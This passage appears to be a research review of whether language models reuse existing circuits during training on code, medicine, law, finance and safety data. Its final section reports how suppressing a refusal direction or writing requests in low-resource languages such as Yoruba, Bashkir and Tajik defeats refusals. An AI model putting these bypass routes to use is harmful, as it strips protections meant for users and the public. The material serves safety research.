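The answer could depend on how many components the search keeps. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, looked for circuits that make code models write Rust, C# or PHP instead of Python. When the search could keep 12 components, 1 of 15 circuits beat random sets of the same size, but when it could keep 40, 6 of 15 did. The preference they were studying almost disappeared when they replaced constructed prompts with naturally occurring code. An experiment on reuse should therefore try several circuit sizes and more than one style of prompt, and compare the circuits it finds with equal-sized circuits for an unrelated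 task. Comparing the code-trained model with a copy of the base model trained for equally long on ordinary text would separate the effect of code from that of more training.

Researchers could also use the six sizes of Qwen to test whether sharing circuits improves performance. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared circuits for sums written in numerals and in words. Across 13 models, those whose two circuits overlapped more tended to be more accurate on sums in English words (a correlation of 0.75). If code training improves entity tracking through shared circuits, the models whose prose and Python circuits overlap most should improve most at entity tracking in prose. With six models, the test could detect only a strong relationship.

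Existing model pairs don't show whether the old circuits developed for English or for code, at least where the base model had already seen code. To settle this, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text without any code and then train it on code. Any old component that the model used for Python would then have to come from its training on English. Parra's English models would let researchers test this for grammar with little compute, but models this small, trained only on simple stories, may be unable to track entities at all.

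## What does further training on medical, legal or financial text change inside?

Hospital letters, contracts and company reports differ from general text mainly in vocabulary, facts and style. They use ordinary grammar, and their arguments rarely need a new kind of reasoning. A medical corpus, for example, includes terms such as "hydromyelia" (a widening of the central canal of the spinal cord) and uses "tears" to mean damage to a muscle. It also contains thousands of facts about drugs and diseases, and its documents follow fixed formats.

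If models reuse circuits whenever new text requires an operation they already perform, they should keep using most of their circuits after training on specialist text. Attention heads that handle grammatical agreement, for example, are as useful in a contract as in a novel. Learning new terms might mostly require changes in the layers nearest the input and output, as learning a new language seems to.

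It is harder to predict how further training adds facts. According to Geva and colleagues (2023), MLPs in the lower layers add information about a subject to the residual stream, and attention heads in the middle and later layers then extract the requested attribute. A new fact would therefore require new content in the MLPs, but the existing heads could retrieve it. Disabling those heads should then impair recall of both old and new facts. If training had instead built a parallel circuit, some heads would retrieve only the new facts.

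### Learning invented biographies

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* tracked recall circuits while models learned facts about 50,000 people. The training text, about 10 million tokens long, gave each person a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. Four-fifths of the people had invented names, and the rest had the names of real celebrities but invented facts. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times. The researchers continued pretraining four models, from GPT-2 small to Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), for 7 to 25 passes through the text.

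They extracted circuits at successive checkpoints in three steps:

1. They paired a prompt such as "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of" with one about another person whose name had the same number of tokens.
2. They used EAP-IG to estimate how much each edge contributed to the model's preference for the right city over the other person's.
3. They kept enough of the highest-scoring edges to reproduce over 70% of the full model's performance. This took 8,000 edges in GPT-2 small, about a quarter of the total, and 50,000 in Phi-1.5, about 6%.

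They then tested each circuit on other prompts, counting how often the first token of the right answer was among its ten most probable tokens. Recall was consistently better for the celebrities than for the invented people. The researchers conclude that models learn new facts more easily when the facts relate to something they have already learned. This would help medical training, which often adds facts about familiar drugs and diseases.

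However, the names may explain part of the difference. The researchers made the invented names by randomly combining first, middle and last names from fixed lists, so many people shared parts of their names. Celebrities' names are more distinctive and had appeared in the models' earlier training data, so they may have been easier to tell apart even if the models used no stored information about the celebrities.

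Comparing rare and common facts gives better evidence that circuits are shared. Circuits extracted from facts about rarely mentioned people worked about as well on facts about frequently mentioned people as circuits extracted from those facts did. Models therefore seem to recall rare facts poorly because they have stored them poorly, not because they use a different circuit.

### How the recall circuits form

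The researchers measured how far a few edges dominate a circuit by calculating the entropy of the edges' shares of its total importance. A circuit of 8,000 equally important edges would have an entropy of log 8,000, or about 9.0, and the value falls as importance is concentrated in fewer edges. Entropy fell quickly until epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium, and epoch 1 in the two larger models, then more slowly. The researchers call these phases formation and optimisation.

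In GPT-2 small, they also tested the set of edges from one checkpoint with the weights of other checkpoints. No set improved during the formation phase, but all improved during the optimisation phase. Sets from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than earlier sets. The choice of edges therefore matters, though much of the improvement came from better weights within the same edges.

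The researchers classified attention heads by which words in the prompt they used to promote the answer. Mover heads rely at least ten times as much on the person's name as on the words for the relation, such as "lives in the city of", and relation heads do the opposite. In both GPT-2 models, the share of mover heads rose from almost zero during the formation phase while the share of relation heads fell, mostly in the middle and later layers. Both shares then stabilized, but recall kept improving.

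The researchers infer from this pattern that later layers first learn to extract facts and lower layers then store more about each person. The claim about lower layers is less certain because it rests on the stable circuit structure and on logit-lens readings in which the answer appeared before the last layers. The researchers did not intervene on the lower MLPs to test it.

The growth in mover heads looks like the result of new mechanisms, but it could also come from reusing existing heads. Before training, the model has no information about Liora Shane Driscoll, so no head can retrieve her city from her name. The model can only make cities in general more likely, which is what relation heads do. A head that already retrieves the cities of real people could therefore be absent from the early circuit and appear in it later without changing its function.

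The study can't separate these explanations because it compares each circuit with the one at the end of training, not with the circuit the original model used for facts it already knew. A direct test would be to find the attention heads that retrieve known facts in the original model, then disable them in the trained model while it recalls new facts.

The biographies are also only a controlled stand-in for a specialist corpus. They contain almost no new vocabulary, and their facts are independent, so a person's employer does not help to predict their birthday. In medicine, a drug's class does help to predict its side effects, so a model may be able to reuse more of its existing knowledge when it learns medicine than when it memorises random employers.

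### Style before facts

Experiments with real medical text suggest that models learn its style sooner than its facts. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight Qwen chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to German medicine, using a corpus of 9.5 billion tokens. At 18 checkpoints per model, they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions and had GPT-5-mini choose between the free-text answers of the adapted and original models.

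| Measure | Median tokens needed for 90% of the final gain or change |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's preference | 1.7 billion |
| Change in the distribution of output tokens | 1.9 billion |
| Accuracy on medical questions | 3.5 billion |

GPT-5-mini's ratings for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its ratings for factuality improved until the end of training. The difference in speed between preference and accuracy is uncertain, because only six models had usable curves for both (p = 0.06). But *MedLLM* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model with 0.1 billion parameters. The model's perplexity on medical text halved within 10,000 steps, yet it answered 27.9% of four-choice medical questions correctly, barely better than guessing.

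Learning style before facts is consistent with reuse. A model could adopt a medical style by strengthening features it already has for formal or technical prose, whereas it has to store each new fact. But the order would probably be the same if the model built separate circuits for medical text, because every document provides practice in the style, while a particular fact may appear in only a few.

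Doll and colleagues found no catastrophic forgetting on general tests, but they had merged the weights of every adapted checkpoint with those of the original chat model before testing. The merging probably restored some of what training had changed, so the result is weak evidence of how much continued pretraining alone preserves. They also didn't test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

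### Do medical models know more medicine?

Researchers disagree about whether medical training helps. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven public medical language models with the models they were built from. They optimised the prompts separately for each model and accounted for statistical uncertainty. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and statistically tied in 49.8%. Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models, also fine-tuned the models for question answering, and reached the same conclusion. General models may already have learned much of what the medical corpora contain.

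The German results are more favourable but uneven. Within their model families, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B had the largest relative gains in accuracy on medical questions, while Qwen2.5 0.5B ended slightly below its original score. On German questions from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians, only Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B scored higher than their original versions. General models have probably seen less medical text in German than in English, so German may offer more room for improvement.

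These results limit what internal comparisons can show about reuse, which means that old components perform a new task. If a medical model answers no more questions correctly than its base model, finding the old components intact may only show that it learned little from the training. If it answers fewer correctly, an internal difference may be damage rather than adaptation. Comparisons are most useful on questions that the base model reliably gets wrong and the medical model reliably gets right.

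### The same components in a medical model

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data, on two tasks based on patient records. UltraMedical did worse on both. It scored 74.1% against 76.1% at choosing the definition of a medical term from five options, and 53.1% against 58.8% at deciding whether a word was jargon in its context.

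The researchers used the fact that components add their outputs to the residual stream to split each model's answer scores into a sum:

scores = Σ w_j (U · C_j),

where C_j is the output of component j after normalisation, U contains the unembedding rows for the answer letters, and w_j is a weight that is normally 1. They then calculated how accurate each component would be if it chose the answers alone.

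Medical fine-tuning left the model dependent on largely the same components. Their importance rankings in the original and fine-tuned models were similar, with a rank correlation, weighted toward the top of the list, of 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon. The same three attention heads and one MLP topped both lists for definitions. Disabling the top 20 components reduced either model's accuracy on definitions to chance, and disabling components from the other model's list did about as much damage.

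Fine-tuning did change how strongly some existing components influenced the answer. UltraMedical wrongly called a word jargon, such as "tablet", in 367 of the 368 jargon questions that it got wrong and the original model got right. When Keng and Sun kept the model fixed and trained only the weights w_j, UltraMedical's accuracy on jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, mainly because the new weights almost eliminated one head in layer 30 and the MLP in layer 29. The same procedure lowered the original model's accuracy by a percentage point. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened existing components too much.

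This resembles the first of the four outcomes, the same circuit strengthened, except that the strengthening made the model worse. The evidence also has some gaps:

- The sum includes only each component's direct effect on the answer. Keng and Sun acknowledge that training could have reorganised earlier components that act through later ones.
- Components that produce the answer letter would rank highly on any multiple-choice test. Keng and Sun report no non-medical control for the definitions task, so some of the shared components may have nothing to do with medicine.
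- Disabling the top components for the jargon task did little more harm than disabling random ones.

A separate test shows that the model already had some useful components before medical training. In the original model, nine of the 1,056 components ranked in the top 50 for both medical and materials-science jargon but outside the top 50 for ordinary yes-or-no questions. If the three rankings were unrelated, about two would meet these conditions. The nine components seem to recognise technical language in general, so a model could reuse them in several specialist domains.

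### The effect of the training objective

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* reports a more successful case. The researchers trained two versions of a 22-layer French encoder, first on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text and then in a second phase of 1 billion tokens. One version filled in hidden words in both phases. The other predicted the next token in the first phase and returned to filling in hidden words in the second. The table gives average F1 scores, from 0 to 100, on eight biomedical tasks.

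| Training on biomedical text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 56.7 |
| Hidden words in both phases | 58.9 |
| Next token, then hidden words | 61.6 |
| Next token with layers 0–7 frozen, then hidden words | 59.3 |
| Next token with layers 8–14 frozen, then hidden words | 61.2 |
| Next token, then hidden words with layers 0–7 frozen | 61.2 |

Both versions were trained on the same text, so the 2.7-point difference between them comes from the training objective, not the domain. Freezing layers 8 to 14 removed little of the new objective's advantage, but layers 0 to 7 had to change during the first phase for the model to benefit.

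With layers 0 to 7 frozen in the first phase, the encoder still benefited from medical text, scoring 2.6 points higher than the original. This was slightly more than the gain from training it to fill in hidden words throughout. However, those layers could still change during the final billion tokens. The researchers also ran no freezing experiment on the version that always filled in hidden words, so their results don't show where medical text itself requires changes.

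The changes in the early layers lasted. Measured with CKA, the two versions differed 5 to 44 times as much in layers 0 to 7 as two hidden-word versions trained with different random seeds. Training on hidden words for another 8 billion tokens barely reduced the overall difference. In the middle and late layers, changing the objective made about as much difference as changing the seed.

Two encoders trained on the same medical text with the same objective, but with different random seeds, ended up with quite different middle and late representations. When other studies compare a single model before and after specialist training, some of the changes they attribute to the domain could therefore depend partly on chance.

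The new objective helped less in English, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The researchers suggest that the original English encoder had already been trained on biomedical text, so it had less to learn. But 10 billion tokens of ordinary hidden-word training raised the smaller English encoder's average by 2.4 points, compared with 2.2 for the French one. If the English encoder had much less to learn, one would expect this gain to be smaller too, although the two languages' tests aren't directly comparable.

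These findings may not apply to medical versions of Llama or Qwen. The lasting changes in the early encoder layers came from switching training objectives, but these models are trained to predict the next token both before and during specialist training.

### When specialist text improves representations

In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) varied the training text while keeping the objective fixed. They continued pretraining BERT, an English encoder, on seven collections that included film reviews, news and medical abstracts. They then left the encoder unchanged and tested its representations by training simple classifiers for nine tasks on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples.

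Continued pretraining improved the representations for some tasks and made them worse for others. The gains depended on how much the training text resembled the text of the task. One measure of resemblance was coverage:

coverage = |N_t ∩ N_c| / |N_t|,

where N_t is the set of distinct word sequences in the task text and N_c the set in the training text. If the task contains 10,000 distinct sequences and 6,000 of them also occur in the training text, coverage is 0.6. Across the nine tasks, the rank correlation between coverage and improvement was 0.74. A large corpus tends to cover more sequences whatever its subject, so size may explain part of this. A second measure, which compares how common the sequences are in each text, gave a correlation of 0.57.

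A broad label such as "medical" may therefore be a poor guide to how related two kinds of text are. Research abstracts and patient records share a subject but may have few phrases in common. The study supports this only indirectly, since only one of its corpora was medical, and that corpus contained just 1.8 million words. The study also didn't disable any components, so the better representations could come from strengthening old features or forming new ones.

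### Financial filings and legal documents

The financial and legal results are losses and test scores, which are less direct evidence of internal change. Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens from American company filings. Loss on other filings fell for both models, mostly within the first 200 million tokens. Loss on Wikipedia text varied by only about 0.01, although the training data contained no general text and training could change every weight.

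Ponnock concludes that financial language is regular and easy to learn, and that the models forgot almost nothing. Mild training could also explain both results, since the learning rate was a twentieth of that in the Basque experiment and the models were trained on less than a tenth as much text. Filings are also in English, which the models already handled well. Financial training of this kind meets most of the conditions that favour reuse, even without mixing in old data.

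However, a stable loss doesn't show that every old circuit survived. A change of 0.01 in loss changes perplexity by about 1%, but in the worked example for Basque, losing in-context learning entirely raised perplexity by only about 0.2%. Ponnock also didn't test the models on financial tasks, so it is unclear what they gained from the lower loss.

*Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (Faroz, 2025) describes FinPythia, which Xie and colleagues made by training Pythia-6.9B on about 24 billion financial tokens. Its average accuracy on financial tasks rose by 8.3 percentage points, and it maintained its scores on general tests. This makes FinPythia a better candidate for circuit analysis than a medical model that performs no better than the model it was trained from.

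For legal text, Doll and colleagues describe experiments by Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. For the same amount of computation, the specialised models did better than general ones at every size, and the advantage grew with size. But the experiments measured perplexity on multiple-choice questions. The German medical models learned wording and facts at different speeds, so lower perplexity alone can't show whether a legal model has learned more law or become more used to legal wording.

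## What does this suggest about how deep safety fine-tuning goes?

Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, either by training it on example answers or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. This safety fine-tuning might remove harmful abilities, or it might leave them in place and only make the model less likely to use them. The research on new languages and domains suggests an answer by extrapolation:

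1. Models that train on billions of tokens of a new language or domain mostly reuse their existing mechanisms.
2. Safety fine-tuning uses far less data.
3. Safety fine-tuning therefore probably redirects existing mechanisms and leaves the underlying abilities in place.

Safety training is shallow in one sense if it changes when a model uses an ability but not the ability itself. Researchers also call it shallow if it affects only the first few words of an answer, or if later training easily undoes it. Safety training can have one of these properties without the others.

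### How secure the premises are

The evidence doesn't fully support the first premise. Models can learn a language with many of their middle layers frozen, but unrestricted training changes those layers too. The language studies also didn't track a known circuit through continued pretraining. The entity-tracking study came closer, with fine-tunes similar in size to safety training, but it covered only one task.

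The second premise is true of published experiments. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained models on 1,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones. Assuming 200 tokens per example, that is 2 million tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the Basque text that Elhady and colleagues used. Commercial developers may use much more. The amount of text is also an imperfect guide to how much a model changes, since the small English–French model lost much of its French after brief English-only training.

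Safety fine-tuning seems to meet most of the other conditions for reuse. It requires little new vocabulary and few new facts, and developers often mix ordinary instructions in with the safety data. So the conclusion doesn't depend only on the amount of data.

### Differences between safety and language training

A model that can't write Finnish has to learn how, but a model that can explain how to do something harmful needs no comparable new ability to decline. Safety training is more like controlling which language a model writes in. Llama3-8B could already write Italian, and disabling a few neurons made it do so. This similarity makes the extrapolation's conclusion more plausible, but it also means the first premise supports that conclusion less, because studies of how models learn a language provide little evidence about how they select a behaviour.

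Continued pretraining also differs from safety training in its objective. It teaches a model to predict every token of varied text, while safety training often rewards a narrow range of answers. Changing only the objective had lasting effects on the French biomedical encoder, so results from next-token training may not apply to preference training.

A small update can also be shallow for reasons unrelated to reuse. Zhang and colleagues found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They then trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. The models learned either response almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for requests outside the training data. Such training may teach little more than a stock phrase, whatever mechanisms the model already has.

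The researchers also trained models on responses that explained why each request was harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after safety training, and again after training on 10,000 harmless instructions.

| Model | Fixed refusals, after safety training | Fixed refusals, after further training | Specific responses, after safety training | Specific responses, after further training |
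|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

All three models ended up safer when trained on specific responses than on fixed refusals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that specific responses also make safety more durable, but the table clearly supports this only for Llama. In Qwen, the share of harmful responses rose by 30 percentage points with specific responses and by 26 with fixed refusals. The wording of the training answers evidently affects safety, but specific responses don't consistently slow its loss.

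### Refusal before safety training

If safety training reuses a refusal mechanism, the base model should already have one. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that pretrained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refuse 15 to 48% of harmful queries before safety training. In each model, a circuit with less than 1% of the parameters refused every harmful query when run alone. Disabling that circuit in the full model reduced refusals to less than 1%.

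The models may have learned to refuse from web text, which now includes many conversations with chatbots. Wherever the ability came from, safety training doesn't have to build it from nothing. But a circuit that refuses every harmful query might also refuse harmless ones. In that case, the circuit would produce refusals, and other components would have to determine when to use it.

These ablations cover only base models, so they don't show that the same components produce refusals after safety training.

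### One refusal direction in many languages

Chat models have a refusal direction, which researchers estimate by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing it makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and strengthening it makes the model refuse more often. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction estimated in one language works in others. They translated English requests into 13 languages and used an automatic classifier to judge the models' answers.

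Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Across several model families, suppressing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every other language where it had been low. Suppressing directions estimated from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects, with compliance generally close to or above 90%. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

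Safety training evidently doesn't create a separate refusal mechanism for each language. Shared concepts in the middle layers could explain this, since a mechanism that responds to the meaning of a request can work in any language that expresses it. But safety training could also have built a new mechanism that uses those concepts. The transfer of refusal across languages is therefore evidence that refusal uses shared representations, not that the refusal circuit existed before safety training.

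The interventions provide more evidence for the extrapolation's other claim, that abilities remain in place. If suppressing one direction makes a model comply, safety training can't have removed its ability to produce the answers. But a compliance rate doesn't measure how useful those answers are, so some abilities may have weakened.

Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues. Wang and colleagues describe the refusal direction as downstream of recognising harm. In Llama 3.1, activations for harmful and harmless requests formed much more distinct clusters in English than in German, Chinese or Thai. Poor recognition could therefore explain some failures in other languages even where the refusal direction works. But the clustering score is not a reliable guide by itself, because it was higher in Yoruba than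 in German.

According to *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Jain and colleagues (2024) found that safety fine-tuning makes only small changes to the weights, which group the activations for unsafe requests together. This fits the idea that training connects existing knowledge of harm to refusal, but small weight changes alone can't establish it.

### Languages in which models rarely refuse

Yoruba was the only language in the 2025 study that clearly had little safety protection. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the analysis with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with. Each of the last four columns shows the result of suppressing the direction estimated from one language.

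| Language of the requests | No intervention | English direction | Belarusian direction | Bashkir direction | Tajik direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 43.9 | 71.9 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 89.5 | 72.2 | 88.6 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 84.6 | 92.0 |

Directions therefore transfer to varying degrees. The English direction works in every language, and the Belarusian one works nearly as well in English, even though the model complies with a quarter of harmful Belarusian requests. There was already some sign of this in the earlier results, where Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21% of harmful requests in Thai, yet the Thai direction transferred well.

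Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusal in any language. This is fair for the Bashkir direction but too strong for the Tajik one, which nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian and raised it from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. Results for Bashkir and Tajik requests are harder to interpret because the model complied with most of them before any intervention.

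Much of the machinery for refusing seems to be available in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful requests in these languages don't activate it strongly enough. Strengthening the English refusal direction reduced compliance with such requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Weak transfer from these languages therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they have separate refusal mechanisms. The model refuses only about one in eight harmful requests in Bashkir, so there is little refusal behaviour from which to estimate a direction. The Bashkir direction was also nearly unrelated to the English one at the layer used for the interventions but more similar to it in later layers, while the Tajik direction was more similar in earlier ones.

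The study covers one model and relies on machine translation. Ivanova checked the translations using her non-native knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. Poor translations could have made some requests harder to recognise as harmful.

Studies of individual neurons also find partial sharing. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified neurons that contribute to safety in English and in a language with less training data. Disabling these shared neurons harmed safety in the second language more than expected from their number. Part of this effect may come from the selection method, since a neuron that passes the test in two languages is less likely to be a false positive. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found broad transfer in models that process images as well as text. Neurons identified in German transferred better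 to French and Spanish than those identified in Chinese did.

### How safety changes during domain training

If safety training only redirects a model, later training on an unrelated subject might easily undo it. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medical, legal and code data in turn, using 5,000 examples from each domain. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5 and finally 43.6. The final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders of the domains. Performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8.

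The safety score averages a refusal rate with tests of truthfulness and social bias, so these figures don't show how much refusal declined. The starting score is also surprisingly high. Even with perfect refusal and no measured bias, the model would need 74% on the truthfulness test to reach it. Gemma-2 2B, a smaller but newer model, scored 53% on one version of that test in another study.

That study, *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026), found much smaller losses. Paramkusham fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B separately on healthcare, legal and financial data and tested them on 200 harmful requests. The share of requests the models didn't refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was in Gemma after healthcare training, from 1.5% to 11.8%.

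Guo and colleagues found larger losses than Paramkusham did. A larger update doesn't explain the difference, because Paramkusham used the same LoRA rank and learning rate, and more examples per domain. The two studies used different models, tests and numbers of successive domains.

An earlier version of Paramkusham's results appeared to show that Llama failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training. Most of these were refusals that the scoring program missed because they were written with curly apostrophes. The corrected figure was 10.2%, compared with 8.5% before training. Some apparent losses of safety may therefore be changes in how the model writes its refusals.

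### Why fragility doesn't measure depth

Even a real loss of safety doesn't show that safety training was shallow, because models can also forget abilities from pretraining, as Llama 2 did with in-context learning. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting. They fine-tuned models from three families on mathematics, sentiment analysis and code, and found that established methods for preventing forgetting kept the models safer than standard fine-tuning did. The most effective method replayed safety examples and trained the model to reproduce its earlier output scores on them.

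Guo and colleagues preserved more safety by restricting changes along the weight directions that mattered most for it. Their model scored 85.2 on safety and did only 1.3 points worse on the domain tasks than the model trained without restrictions. The model could therefore learn the new domains without losing its safety behaviour. The safety lost in unrestricted training was mostly due to interference, which can damage a deeply embedded ability as well as a superficial one.

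The stability of MMLU scores in the same experiment is weak evidence that safety is less firmly embedded than general knowledge, because medical and legal question answering gives a model practice in skills that MMLU also tests, while none of the domain data gives it practice in refusing. A fairer comparison would be with a harmless habit that the model learned during the same fine-tuning stage, such as ending every answer with a question. If domain training erased the habit and the refusals at the same rate, the loss would not be specific to safety.

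Refusals that survive later training are also ambiguous evidence of how deep safety fine-tuning goes. A stock refusal could survive because later training happens not to affect the weights that produce it, even if the model has learned little about why a request is harmful.

### Safety data in pretraining

Adding safety data during pretraining offers a useful comparison. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of web text, then gave them similar safety fine-tuning. At that stage, the main models complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences emerged after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems:

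| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests after mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and careful rewrites of unsafe text | 33.6 |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with texts explaining moral reasons | 20.0 |
| The same, with tags marking harmful passages | About 8 |

Adding the tags only during fine-tuning gave about 30% compliance, so early exposure seems to matter. The result in the last row may also partly reflect a method of generating text that uses the tags to avoid likely harmful continuations. But compliance had already fallen to 20.0% without the tags.

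Maini and colleagues infer that safety fine-tuning doesn't remove what a model learned in pretraining. Their results fit this view but don't isolate the effect of timing. The pretraining mix included over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, which was far more than the safety fine-tuning used and more varied. To separate the effect of timing from those of amount and variety, researchers would have to give another model the same safety text after ordinary pretraining.

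The poor result from training on only the safest text also suggests that a model must have learned something about harmful content to refuse it reliably. If so, good safety training depends on existing representations of harm and doesn't simply suppress them.

### Testing safety-trained models directly

Harmful abilities often survive safety fine-tuning. The evidence for this comes mainly from the refusal experiments, and extrapolating from languages adds little. Safety training plausibly uses existing representations of harm and an existing ability to refuse, but cross-language transfer can't establish that it reuses the old refusal circuit. The small amount of safety data is weak evidence for or against such reuse.

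A direct test would compare a base model with its safety-trained version:

1. Find the components that distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the base model, and those that produce refusals.
2. Disable each set in the safety-trained model. Compare the effect with that of disabling equally large circuits for an unrelated task.
3. Copy the activations of the same components from the safety-trained model into the base model. Check whether it refuses more harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.
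4. Repeat the test in several languages and after different amounts of safety training.

If disabling the base model's refusal components in the safety-trained model removed most of its refusals, this would be strong evidence of reuse. If most refusals remained, safety training must have added other components that can produce them. Researchers would still have to measure the underlying abilities separately, by comparing the quality of the two models' answers when neither refuses. Varying the amount of safety data would show whether small updates mostly adjust existing components while larger updates add new ones.
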